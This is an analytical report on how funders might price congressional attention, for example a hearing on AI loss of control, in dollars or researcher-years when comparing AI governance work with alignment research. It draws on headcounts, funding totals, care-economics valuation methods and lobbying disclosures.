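# Converting political attention into dollars or researcher-years when weighing AI governance against alignment research

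## What is being compared: researchers, money and political attention

The field of artificial intelligence (AI) safety tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, including human extinction. Most people in the field do technical alignment research, governance research or advocacy. Technical alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, check whether they do, and limit the damage when they do not. They might, for example, probe a model for hidden goals. Governance researchers work out which laws, standards and treaties would help, which can involve comparing licensing regimes for AI developers. Advocates try to persuade officials or the public to adopt these measures, for instance by asking congressional offices for votes on a licensing bill.

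Philanthropic funders pay for a good deal of AI governance work and alignment research, and recruit for both from overlapping pools of people. A funder with another million dollars, or a young scientist with a year to give, has to guess what the next dollar or year would add in each field. Economists call this the marginal value, as distinct from the average value of everything spent so far. The guess is hard even for work that consists only of salaried labor, though that work can at least be measured in dollars or researcher-years (a researcher-year is one person's full-time research for a year). Much of what governance advocates want is politicians' attention, some of which arrives without anyone in the field having paid for it. That attention has no obvious price, so it is unclear whether anyone can sensibly convert it into dollars or researcher-years, and at what rate.

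### Neglectedness

Funders often start from neglectedness: how few resources a problem receives, as a guide to how much one more unit would achieve. The thought is that the first people to work on a problem take the best opportunities and later arrivals get what is left. To make this exact, people usually assume logarithmic returns. Let $x$ be the resources already going into a problem each year and $V$ the good they do. Then

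$$V(x) = k \ln x, \qquad \frac{dV}{dx} = \frac{k}{x}.$$

The constant $k$ combines how much is at stake with how tractable the problem is. Doubling the resources adds $k \ln 2$, about $0.69k$, whether the doubling goes from $10 million to $20 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. An extra dollar therefore adds a hundredth as much at $1 billion as at $10 million.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that alignment research receives $300 million a year, governance work receives $30 million, and $k$ is the same for both. Another $1 million adds about $k/300$ to alignment and about $k/30$ to governance, so it does ten times as much good in governance. If doubling alignment research would achieve five times as much as doubling governance work, the extra million would do only twice as much good in governance. If doubling alignment research would achieve ten times as much, the extra million would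 do equal good in either field.

Michael Dickens, who surveyed neglected AI safety projects for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, writes that cost-effectiveness "maybe" scales with the inverse of the money invested in a cause. He chose to look at advocacy rather than technical research mainly because he thought advocacy was more neglected. He says he made no serious attempt to measure the two and relied on his sense of where the money goes.

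The assumption breaks down near zero, where $k/x$ goes to infinity and implies that the first dollar into an empty field is infinitely valuable. Real fields often need a minimum size before they have any effect, so paying half a lobbyist's salary may accomplish nothing. A less familiar difficulty is deciding what to count in $x$. Neglectedness is meant to account for all the resources already going into a problem. For governance, these include the hours that legislators and their staff spend on it, which grant databases don't record.

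In the invented example, if the hours that officials already spend on AI risk do as much good as another $30 million would, then $x$ for governance is $60 million and its advantage over alignment falls from ten to five. If those hours are worth $270 million, the advantage disappears. The result therefore depends on the exchange rate, meaning the number of units of one resource treated as worth one unit of another. A funder who counts only grants has set that rate to zero, probably without noticing. A funder can also overcount, because paid advocates produced some of that attention, and adding their salaries to its full value counts the same effort twice.

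### How many people

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the most detailed recent headcount. McAleese listed the organisations he could find and guessed how many full-time AI safety staff each had from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. For September 2025, he counted roughly 600 people in technical work at 67 active organisations and 500 in non-technical work at 49, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. He put growth in technical staff at 21% a year, and if that rate held, there were about 760 by December 2026. Grant money has grown much faster, so the real number may well be higher.

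People who know the organisations think McAleese counted too few people. One commenter put Google DeepMind's safety team at over 40, against the 30 in his table. Another noticed that his revisions of past years always went upward and inferred that the current total might be 50% to 100% too low. McAleese answered that part of the upward drift came from a cruder model, which assumes that each organisation has had its present staff since its founding. If the commenter was right, the total is between 1,650 and 2,200 rather than 1,100. His list also leaves out most people who do relevant work without calling it AI safety, such as academics who study robustness or jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules), researchers at Chinese institutes, social scientists who write on AI policy, and company engineers who spend part of the week on safety. Including them, several thousand is a reasonable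 figure. In places he also counts too many. He lists 25 people at a Cambridge centre where, according to someone who works there, perhaps a quarter of the research bears on the risks of very powerful AI.

A neglectedness estimate depends heavily on who is counted. Counting 4,400 people instead of 1,100 cuts the estimated value of one more person by three quarters. The wider count probably adds many more technical people than governance people, because so many academics work on machine learning, and if so it also changes how the two fields compare.

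"Non-technical" is also a broad label. In the version of McAleese's table that covers 489 people at 45 organisations, the organisations he tags as advocacy employ 79, about one in six. At least 85 others work for governments: 50 at the European AI Office, 25 on the governance side of the UK's AI Security Institute and 10 at its American counterpart. These government staff are hard to classify because they are part of the resources devoted to AI governance and also some of the officials whose attention the advocates want.

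For the United States alone, Dickens relies on an estimate of about three governance researchers for every governance advocate. The estimate comes from Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy. Using websites and LinkedIn profiles, he sorted people by job title and counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to one. He left out government employees, technical researchers and his own ten staff, who expected to lose their jobs because the main safety funders had turned the group down. He had an obvious interest in the result, but the ratio would stay just above three even if all ten of his staff counted as advocates. There would also still be nearly three researchers per advocate if, as he allows, each researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy at half the effectiveness of a professional.

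Green-Lowe thinks this is backwards, more because of the numbers of researchers and advocates than because of the worth of research. He argues that policy research helps only by making advocates more effective, so its value grows with the number of advocates. A building crew of a thousand can use a full-time surveyor, but a crew of two would lose half its builders by making one of them a surveyor. The logarithmic model gives a similar result. With $R$ researchers, $A$ advocates and the same constant $k$ for each group, one more advocate is worth as much as $R/A$ additional researchers, here 3.6.

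The equal constants are the weak spot. They make sense if the field already knows what to ask for, and Dickens believes it does, at least roughly. He writes that more policy research would be useful, but with diminishing returns, and that it would take too long to help if transformative AI is only a few years away. Someone who thinks the available proposals are premature would give research the larger constant and might find three to one about right. Advocacy might also do harm. Dickens takes this possibility seriously, partly because people he respects believe it, though he concluded from his reading on protests that peaceful ones tend to raise public support.

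### How much money

Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is the field's largest philanthropic funder. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Other funders give additional money, including Longview Philanthropy, which directed over $60 million in 2025.

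The price of a researcher-year has to be based on what it costs to employ a particular researcher, including the computing power and support that person needs. Dividing the $351 million by McAleese's figure of 600 technical staff gives $585,000, but that is not the price of a researcher-year. Some of the money goes to security work and to fieldbuilding, such as training programmes that bring people into the field, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the British government pay many of the 600 themselves.

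The totals also can't be used to compare alignment with advocacy, because they don't list policy research or advocacy separately. The closest thing to a split is in the summary of Dickens's review, where "quick estimates" put funding for implementation (drafting bills, briefing officials, communicating with the public) at under a tenth of funding for technical and policy research combined. If those estimates are right, and again assuming equal constants, the next dollar for implementation is worth more than ten dollars for research. The estimates predate the growth of 2026. If Coefficient Giving's funding for its technical portfolio nearly triples while advocacy funding stays flat, the value of one more technical dollar falls by almost two thirds, which widens the gap. AI companies' policy budgets don't narrow it, because according to Dickens they go mostly into opposing safety regulation.

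### Political attention

Political attention is the time and notice that officials and legislatures give an issue. People can observe it only indirectly, through meetings, hearings, bills and public statements such as speeches, and each of these signs is misleading in a different way.

Meetings come closest to measuring the time officials spend on an issue, but most governments disclose few of them. Where records exist, they can show whom officials listen to. In 2023 senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, 84 of them with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Congressional hearings are public and easy to count, but the majority party decides whether they happen. A count of hearings would miss attention such as the August 2026 letter in which House members asked Speaker Mike Johnson for open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies.

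Bills are easy to count too. According to *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, legislators in 48 American states introduced 1,346 bills on AI in 2026. That total is a poor measure of attention to catastrophic risk, because AI now comes up in almost every policy debate and a bill on chatbots and children counts as much as one on frontier models. Investigations have the same problem. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what lawmakers have promised to investigate when Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027. Its headings include chips, data centres, immigration surveillance, Elon Musk's companies and the media regulator, and only some of this attention to technology could touch on whether people can keep advanced AI under control.

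The best evidence on that narrower subject is what members of Congress have said in public. In January 2026, *What Washington Says About AGI* (Roe 2026) used one language model to search for every member's statements on AI and another to score them. It found that about 20 members took artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work) seriously, and it found no substantial quotes on AI from 151. By the middle of the year, about 40 members, or about 7% of Congress, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. Only a handful had done so in early 2023. In November, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram 2026) graded the members of the incoming Congress and found 42 senators and 120 representatives, 30% of the two chambers, on record as taking catastrophic risk seriously.

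These numbers can't be read as a growth curve, because they come from different tests applied to different people. Amram graded a Congress that has not yet met. He also had a language model assign the first grades, then checked them for nearly all the senators but far fewer of the representatives. Some of the rise is surely real, given what happened in September, but these counts can't show whether attention has doubled or quadrupled since the summer.

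Counting members has a more basic problem. Roe lists 21 members who take AGI seriously, and he describes seven of them as concerned only or mostly with beating China to it. Their attention may push policy in the opposite direction from the one safety advocates want, so a conversion that gives every member's attention a positive value could get the sign wrong for a third of the list.

It helps to distinguish attention from salience, agreement and political will, which resemble it. Salience is how prominent an issue is to voters or officials compared with other issues. In mid-2025, 47% of Americans told YouGov that AI would affect society negatively, but only about 1% mentioned it when Gallup asked them, unprompted, to name the country's most important problem. Agreement is a shared judgement about how bad the problem is and what to do about it. Political will is the readiness of people with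 power to commit resources to acting, such as floor time, votes and the goodwill of colleagues.

In September 2026, political attention to AI had rarely been higher, but agreement lagged well behind. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit the AI company Anthropic after four months, wrote on social media that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and several current employees backed him up. Within a week, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members, mostly Democrats with a handful of Republicans, were calling for urgent action. One senior Democrat on a committee said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", but still supported a special committee on AI, partly so that their own staff would not have to spend time on the subject. Others wanted a kill switch, a ban on superintelligence, or slow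 and careful lawmaking that let AI flourish.

Congress showed few signs of the will to pass broad AI legislation. The House had four working days left before the election, and the Speaker planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres but gave no sign of anything broader. A few days later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive and that President Trump still opposed regulation. By mid-2026, before the panic, around 40 members had discussed AGI or loss of control, but a rough count found only about three who had sponsored legislation on it. Public statements are weak evidence of what members privately believe, and even sincere concern may not lead to votes. A commenter on Roe's post who works in politics warned that a member can sincerely voice concern about a problem and then vote against every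 bill that addresses it, because every bill has some flaw to point to.

### One hearing as a test case

A hearing is a convenient thing to try to price because it takes an identifiable number of hours, uses a slot that could have gone to something else, and might lead to further action. For example, Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes from a 2025 House hearing where Representative Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, called artificial superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats" and asked whether a country might lose control of its own systems. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, said the day's testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

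The example to be valued is a single-session hearing by one congressional committee on loss of control of advanced AI. Its inputs are invented for easy arithmetic, and nobody has measured them for this hearing or any other.

- The hearing takes 400 hours of staff time, which is ten weeks' work for one person. That covers finding and briefing witnesses, writing questions and background papers, and following up.
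- It raises the chance that Congress enacts a provision on loss of control by 0.5 percentage points, for instance from 4% to 4.5%. This is the difference from a world in which the committee holds no such hearing and everything else goes on as before.
- The provision, once enacted, would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1 percentage point, for instance from 10% to 9%.

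## What it means to say one resource is worth so much of another

Suppose a lobbyist says that a hearing on loss of control of AI is worth $200,000. The lobbyist might mean that a firm would charge that much to arrange such a hearing, or that the committee gave up other business worth that much to hold it. The lobbyist could also mean that $200,000 of alignment research would reduce the risk of catastrophe as much as the hearing does, or that some funder would pay $200,000 to make the hearing happen. These four amounts could differ widely.

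Saying that one resource is worth so much of another can mean several things, and economists have names for them. Replacement cost is what it would cost to buy the same amount of something. Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative given up. Where a fixed limit forces the choice, as with a legislature's floor time, the value of one more unit of the limited thing is its shadow price. Effect equivalence treats two resources as equal when they change an outcome by the same amount, so people must pick an outcome first. Willingness to pay is what somebody would give for the thing. Researchers can ask people for it (stated) or infer it from what they buy (revealed).

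### An hour of unpaid care

Health economists have long had to price the hours people spend looking after a frail or disabled relative, even though nobody sells those hours. In *The economic value of time of informal care and its determinants*, Oliva-Moreno, Peña-Longobardo and colleagues (2019) used interviews with about 600 unpaid carers in two Spanish regions, Granada and Gipuzkoa, and valued the same hours in several ways.

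The replacement-cost estimate used the price of professional home help, €13.00 an hour in Granada and €19.06 in Gipuzkoa, which averaged €15.90 across the sample. The opportunity-cost estimate used regional wages for paid work that carers had given up, and a domestic worker's minimum wage of €5.05 an hour for time taken from housework and leisure. Most of the care time came from housework and leisure, so the average was €5.40 an hour.

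They also showed each carer cards with sums from nothing to €15 a day and asked which would be enough to take on one more daily hour of care. They used similar cards to ask what the carer would pay for a professional to take over an hour. On average, carers wanted €5.83 to provide an extra hour but would pay only €2.84 to be spared one.

The study has no figure for effect equivalence, so the one in the table is invented. That figure is based on the assumptions that 25 hours of family care prevent one night in hospital and that the health service could prevent the same night by spending €200 on nurses' visits.

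| Meaning of "worth" | Value of one hour of care |
|---|---|
| Replacement cost | €15.90 |
| Opportunity cost | €5.40 |
| Effect equivalence (invented) | €8.00 |
| Willingness to accept payment for providing it | €5.83 |
| Willingness to pay to be spared it | €2.84 |

The highest figure is more than five times the lowest, and the order of the methods also varies. A 2026 review, *Measuring and valuing spillover effects in caregivers and families*, found that opportunity cost often exceeds replacement cost, particularly for carers who cut back paid work. The Spanish study found the reverse, largely because the researchers valued an hour of leisure at €5.05.

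Which of these numbers is right depends on the decision. A family deciding whether to hire help needs the replacement cost, and a government worried about carers leaving their jobs needs the opportunity cost. A health service dividing a budget between nurses and support for families needs effect equivalence. A funder choosing between AI governance and alignment research is in much the same position as the health service, because it cares about an outcome.

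Such a funder can still use replacement cost as a ceiling. If professionals offer an equally good hour for €15.90, nobody needs to pay more than that to make up for a lost hour. But the ceiling is a poor guide to value when people wouldn't buy the replacement. The average Spanish carer would have paid less than a fifth of the professional price, though the person receiving the care might have valued it more.

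### Four tests for an exchange rate

A number attached to a resource works as an exchange rate only if people can calculate with it, and even the simplest calculations require the number to meet certain conditions.

The rate has to hold at the margin, meaning for the next unit gained or lost. Take a carer in Granada who has left work and provides 75 hours of care a week. Under the Spanish method, 37.5 of those hours count as lost paid work at €14.12 each and the other 37.5 count as lost leisure at €5.05 each. The total is about €719 a week, or €9.59 an hour on average. But if someone takes over one hour of care, the carer gets back an hour of leisure worth €5.05. Using the average would value that hour at nearly twice as much.

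Two lots together must also be worth the sum of what each is worth alone. Two carers in Granada who have each given up a full-time job to provide 37.5 hours a week provide care worth €1,059 between them. One carer providing the same 75 hours provides care worth €719, so no single price per hour gives both totals.

Converting one resource into another at a fixed rate requires that more of each is always better. Extra people in a kitchen help until it gets crowded, and then they get in the way. Attention from members of Congress who mainly want to beat China to AGI may likewise do safety more harm than good.

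Finally, converting A to B and then B to C has to give the same result as converting A to C directly. If $r_{AB}$ is the number of units of B treated as worth one unit of A, then

$$r_{AB} \times r_{BC} = r_{AC}.$$

Converting one resource into another and back must therefore return the original amount. The Spanish figures fail this test if anyone mixes the carers' two prices. An hour of care becomes €5.83 at their selling price, and that money becomes just over two hours at their buying price of €2.84. The extra hour appears only because the calculation switches between two meanings of "worth". Keeping to one meaning throughout avoids the error, but this is harder when one person prices researchers by salary and another prices hearings by their effects.

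A rate can fail these tests over a large range and still be useful over a small one. Currency rates would move if someone tried to exchange a country's whole money supply, but tourists use them without trouble. Anyone who states a rate has to state the range over which it holds.

### The price of a researcher-year

Money and researcher-years are easier to convert, because organisations trade one for the other whenever they hire. The price of a researcher-year is its replacement cost, meaning salary plus overheads such as office space, management and computing.

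Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives a recent budget. Forethought is a nonprofit that studies how the world might handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. For 2026 it planned to spend $4.1 million on the equivalent of 12.93 full-time staff, or $5.1 million on 16.02 if it raised enough to expand. The smaller budget works out at about $317,000 per person. The test at the margin calls for the cost of the added people, which is

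$$\frac{\$5.1\text{m} - \$4.1\text{m}}{16.02 - 12.93} \approx \$324{,}000.$$

From here on, this report uses a price of $324,000 per researcher-year. Forethought rounds its totals to the nearest $100,000, so the added cost per person could be between about $291,000 and $356,000. The headcount includes all staff, so the cost per researcher is higher.

Computing power can make technical research cost much more. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a $108 million base grant to a new alignment research organisation, with $52 million more that depends on hiring and computing needs. The base includes money for Resolution to give to other researchers, so dividing the total by its staff wouldn't give a price per researcher. Coefficient Giving has also been encouraging the organisations it funds to budget more for computing and pay higher salaries, so the price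 is probably rising. The number of researcher-years a given sum buys falls in proportion as the price rises. At $500,000 per researcher-year, it buys about 65% as many as at $324,000.

The $324,000 figure passes the tests reasonably well if the funder wants a few more researchers. It would fail for a funder who wanted 500 at once, because junior researchers need supervision and a shortage of senior people already limits how many juniors technical organisations can take on. The price also doesn't measure what a researcher-year achieves. A funder who pays it values the year at $324,000 or more, possibly ten times as much.

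### Quality-adjusted research years

Some researchers are more productive than others, and some topics matter more. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) uses a unit meant to account for both, the quality-adjusted research year. The center is a nonprofit that does research and tries to enlarge the field, and it wanted to compare its own programmes, including a research prize and a social event at a machine learning conference.

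One unit is a year of work, 2,000 hours, by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning. The scientist works now, at peak productivity, on something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making models resist inputs designed to fool them. Everyone else counts for more or less than one. The expected total for one person is

$$Q = s\,a\int_0^{60} h(t)\,\rho(t)\,p(t)\,d(t)\,m(t)\,dt,$$

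where $s$ is a weight for the type of job, $a$ is ability, $h$ is research time, $\rho$ is the relevance of the topic, $p$ is productivity relative to the person's peak, $d$ is a discount for later work and $m$ is the chance that the person still works in AI after $t$ years. A programme's benefit is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

The center gave scientists a job weight of 1, professors 10, and engineers and PhD students 0.1 each. Research on trojans (hidden behaviours planted in a model) counted ten times as much as adversarial robustness, and research on keeping AI systems from seeking power counted a hundred times as much.

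These weights explain how one year of research can count as 84 units. The center compared its programmes with paying a talented scientist $500,000 to study trojans for a year. It weighted the scientist at ten times average ability and the topic at ten times the relevance, which makes 100 units before other adjustments reduce the total to 84. Each unit therefore costs about $6,000. Paying a talented PhD student $250,000 over five years to do the same research yields 8.7 units, at about $29,000 each.

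The conference social cost $5,200 and came out at 150 units, or $35 each. Most of the difference is in the cost per participant, about $15 for the social and $500,000 for the scientist. The center assumed that very slight shifts in attendees' later research would add up to a lot over many people and years. It also warned that socials don't scale well. A funder with $5 million can't hold a thousand of them and expect 150,000 units, so the $35 average from one small event is a poor guide to what the next dollar would buy.

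The weights pass the consistency test because they multiply. If a professor is worth ten scientists and a scientist is worth ten PhD students, then a professor is worth a hundred PhD students, as the weights imply. Adding people up by weight is less reliable, since a hundred unsupervised students are unlikely to do a professor's work, and a professor is unlikely to do the work of a hundred students. The listed weights also start at zero, so they can't represent harmful research, such as work that makes AI more capable without making it safer.

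The conversion into dollars is much less reliable. Suppose a hearing were worth ten quality-adjusted research years, an invented figure. It would be worth about $350 at the social's price per research year, about $60,000 at the scientist's, and about $290,000 at the PhD student's. The center called its assumptions "first-pass guesses" and acknowledged that the final impact could differ more than a thousandfold between two plausible views of which topics are relevant.

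The exchange rate also depends heavily on timing. The model treated each year of delay as making research 20% less valuable, on the grounds that early work in a small field shapes later work. One research year today is then worth about six research years eight years from now. Someone who thinks research becomes 20% *more* valuable each year, because better models will be available to study, would value one research year today at 0.23 of a research year eight years from now. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 26, even with the same assumptions about researchers' ability and topics.

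The unit has a more basic gap when applied to political attention. When the Center for AI Safety introduced the measure, it noted that any labor from "politicians, lobbyists, or military leaders is implicitly not valued". It suggested modelling later effects, such as reductions in extinction risk, or at least fixing an exchange rate between research years and other goods. A fixed rate would keep a funder's comparisons consistent, but someone would still have to choose the rate.

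### What organisations say a hire is worth

Asking employers seems to avoid the need for the weights. *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019), by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a 2018 survey that asked organisations how much money they would need to be indifferent to a typical recent hire having to "stop working for you or anyone for the next 3 years". A significant fraction said hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sometimes millions. 80,000 Hours advised job seekers and funders not to rely on the exact figures.

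Part of its reasoning was that most respondents probably spent only a couple of minutes on the question. Losing a particular colleague is also easier to picture than how an organisation would adjust or what good it could do with the money. And keeping an employee avoids having to find a replacement, so the answers partly measure how hard hiring is.

A person's output also differs from what the organisation gains by hiring them. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with three invented candidates who would produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, each taking up $100,000 of a manager's time. Subtracting the manager's time leaves $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The best candidate produces 36% more than the runner-up but adds five times as much net value. A fourth candidate producing $90,000 would leave the organisation worse off, so the value of a researcher-year can be negative.

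In 2024 Rethink Priorities asked more careful questions of 25 people at a meeting for leaders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. On average, they would have needed $455,278 to accept their second choice for a senior job over their first, and $1,450,000 to leave the job empty. For junior jobs, the averages were $88,737 and $272,222. Rethink Priorities also asked how much money would be worth as much to the whole movement as gaining a person with the same lifetime potential. The average answer was about $7.3 million for someone like a senior hire and $2 million for someone like a junior hire.

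The value of a senior hire could be $455,000, $1.45 million or $7.3 million, depending on whether the alternative is another applicant, an unfilled position or a person who never joins the movement. The job questions don't specify a number of years, so nobody can convert the answers into a price per researcher-year. Individual answers typically differed by a factor of a hundred to a thousand. Some of that variation could come from confusion, as Rethink Priorities acknowledged, and some from real differences between organisations.

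The weakest part of these surveys may be how they use money. An organisation that can raise funds whenever it needs them has little use for another $500,000, so it will ask for a huge sum before giving up a good employee. Its answer then reflects the low value it places on extra dollars more than the high value of the employee. 80,000 Hours drafted a better question, in which a genie offers either an unusually good applicant or $X for whichever people and organisations the respondent thinks would use it best.

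### Dollars that can lobby and dollars that can't

Even outside surveys, dollars aren't interchangeable. Under American tax law, donors can deduct gifts to charities, known as 501(c)(3)s, from their taxable income, but charities may do only limited lobbying. Social welfare organisations, known as 501(c)(4)s, may lobby without limit in pursuit of their purpose, but donors can't deduct gifts to them.

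Take a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1,000,000 to a charity in 2026. The first 0.5% of income given away, here $25,000, earns no deduction. The remaining $975,000 saves the donor federal tax at 35%, the most that the law allows. The gift therefore costs the donor

$$\$1{,}000{,}000 - 0.35 \times \$975{,}000 = \$658{,}750.$$

For this donor, giving $658,750 to a lobbying nonprofit would be the same sacrifice as giving about $1 million to a charity, so a dollar for lobbying costs as much as about $1.52 for a charity.

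That rate is an opportunity cost, and it applies to one donor and one size of gift. Somebody with an income of $3 million who gives $15,000 gets no deduction, because the whole gift falls within the first 0.5% of income, so the two kinds of dollar cost them the same. State taxes can widen the gap, and gifts of shares that have risen in value need a separate calculation. Private foundations face other rules, including extra oversight of grants to social welfare organisations, and have historically preferred to give to charities, so some of their money may not be available for lobbying at any rate of exchange.

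Suppose for simplicity that an advocate-year also costs $324,000. The donor's $1,000,000 would then pay for 3.09 researcher-years at a charity, and the $658,750 would pay for 2.03 advocate-years at a lobbying nonprofit. Because of this tax difference, an advocate-year has to do at least 1.52 times as much good as a researcher-year for the lobbying gift to be better. Green-Lowe's ratio of 3.6 is well above that threshold, but halving the constant for advocacy would lower the ratio to 1.8, only slightly above it.

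### People who can't easily swap jobs

The same dollar can hire a researcher or a lobbyist, but few people can do both jobs well. Those who can are probably mostly generalists and people early in their careers. An experienced machine learning researcher has usually never drafted a bill or worked in a congressional office. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found little information about what governance organisations need, but some of it pointed to a need for people who combine technical and policy skills, and for experienced political operators. Such people don't always find a suitable job. One person in Britain with five or six years of lobbying and advocacy experience wrote that they had seen only one or two suitable openings in AI safety in six to twelve months of looking.

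The exchange rate between researcher-years and advocate-years depends on which group switches jobs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher who becomes a lobbyist does a fifth of an experienced lobbyist's work in the first year, and that a lobbyist who becomes a researcher does a twentieth of a researcher's work. Getting one advocate-year from researchers then takes five researcher-years. An advocate-year given up by a lobbyist yields only a twentieth of a researcher-year, so the two rates differ by a factor of a hundred.

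A funder can hire people who already have the right skills, and for that purpose the dollar price of each kind of work is a reasonable guide. An alignment researcher wondering whether to spend next year in Washington needs instead to compare how much good they personally would do there with the value of the research they would leave undone.

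## Pricing attention by what lobbying costs

Companies pay lobbyists to get politicians' attention, and US law requires them to report how much they spend. These reports are a natural place to look for an exchange rate between attention and dollars. The lobbying-cost equivalent of some amount of political attention is what it would cost to get that much through lobbying. It is a replacement cost, like valuing an hour of family care at the rate for professional home help.

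### A share of all lobbying

The simplest version needs two numbers: a year's total spending on lobbying, $T$, and the share of officials' attention that an issue receives, $s$. The lobbying-cost equivalent of that attention is

$$L = s \times T.$$

If organisations spend $5 billion a year on lobbying and an issue takes up 1% of officials' attention, that attention is equivalent to $50 million a year in lobbying costs.

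An early calculation of this kind appeared in a comment on an online post about alternatives to working in AI policy. To gauge how hard it is to influence policy, the commenter took two figures from Wikipedia. About 12,000 people were actively lobbying the federal government in 2011, and interest groups spent $3.5 billion lobbying it in 2012. One percent of each is 120 lobbyists and $35 million a year, or about $292,000 per lobbyist, close to the $324,000 price of a researcher-year. The commenter thought 1% was much more than AI policy advocates could use at the time, and that it would be a mistake to spend so much before knowing which policies would help.

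The arithmetic is right, but the inputs are old. Organisations spent $5.08 billion on lobbying in 2025 by one count of the federal disclosures, and about $5.3 billion according to Bloomberg Government, a news and data service. One percent of that is now $51 million to $53 million. Consumer prices rose by about 40% between 2012 and 2025, so most of the increase is inflation.

The commenter priced 1% of lobbying. Treating that as the price of 1% of attention assumes that an issue gets attention in proportion to the money lobbyists receive for it. But officials spend a lot of time on things that few people pay lobbyists to raise, such as emergencies and constituents' problems. Lobbyists also work on federal agencies and the White House, so attributing the whole $5 billion to Congress overstates the price of congressional attention.

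AI's share is also hard to estimate. More than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI issues in 2025, but lobbying firms' income from AI-related work was only about 2.6% of all lobbying spending. A quarter of the total is about $1.3 billion, and 2.6% is about $130 million. The estimates differ so much because the first counts a lobbyist who mentioned AI to a senator once the same as one who worked on nothing else. Neither percentage measures what officials gave their attention to.

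### AI lobbying in 2025 and 2026

The $130 million comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Lobbying firms earned almost that much from AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter, 38% more than a year earlier. The analysts added up the fees in disclosures that matched keywords such as "machine learning" and "large language model", but also "internet of things", "robotics" and "smart glasses". They left out the reports companies file for their in-house lobbyists.

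Company totals include spending on in-house lobbyists, but they also cover every other subject the company lobbies on. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The leading AI developers spend less, but their budgets are growing quickly. Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first quarter, both records at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, found that 11 technology companies and their trade associations spent $41.8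 million in the first half of 2026, 10% more than a year earlier.

The best third-quarter figure for the AI companies comes from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. Its *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, up 23% from the second quarter and 61% from a year earlier. That implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same companies total only $4.4 million. Issue One also puts Alphabet's second-quarter spending at $5.3 million, whereas Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives $3.57 million for Google, Alphabet's subsidiary. The counts probably differ in which subsidiaries and outside firms they include. Growth is best measured within one series, because switching from Issue One's second quarter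 to POGO's third would turn a 23% rise into a 70% rise.

The groups lobbying for AI safety are tiny by comparison. The largest, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, slightly less than one researcher-year costs. Lobbying firms earned about $420 from AI-related work for every dollar the Fund spent on lobbying.

### The price of one hearing

To price the hearing on loss of control, let $S$ be a year's spending on AI lobbying and $n$ the number of congressional hearings on AI that year. The price of one hearing is

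$$p = \frac{S}{n}.$$

$S$ is the $130 million for 2025. A complete count of that year's hearings is harder to find. The online tracker *Hearings*, whose makers describe its coverage as partial, lists only a dozen hearings on AI between March and December. It omits all four from one September week that the law firm Akin Gump covered in *AI Hearings* (2025), and the six significant hearings that another law firm, Freshfields, counted for April in *AI on the Hill* (2025). Adding these gives at least 22 hearings. Congress held April's six despite taking two weeks off, and at that pace it would have held 72 in the year.

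| AI hearings in 2025 | Basis | Price of one hearing | Researcher-years at $324,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | Minimum from the three lists | $5.9 million | 18 |
| 50 | Illustration | $2.6 million | 8 |
| 72 | April's pace all year | $1.8 million | 5.6 |

Fifty hearings looks plausible. For comparison, the Environmental and Energy Study Institute's *On the Hill in 2025* counted 128 hearings on climate, energy and the environment in the House alone. At 50 hearings, the hearing on loss of control has a lobbying-cost equivalent of $2.6 million, or eight researcher-years.

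The price would still be $2.6 million if the hearing had a different subject, took more or less than 400 hours of staff time, or raised the chance of legislation by more or less than half a point. The hearings in the average also have little in common with this one. The tracker's dozen covered subjects such as chatbots, copyright, health care and competition with China, and none had loss of control in its title.

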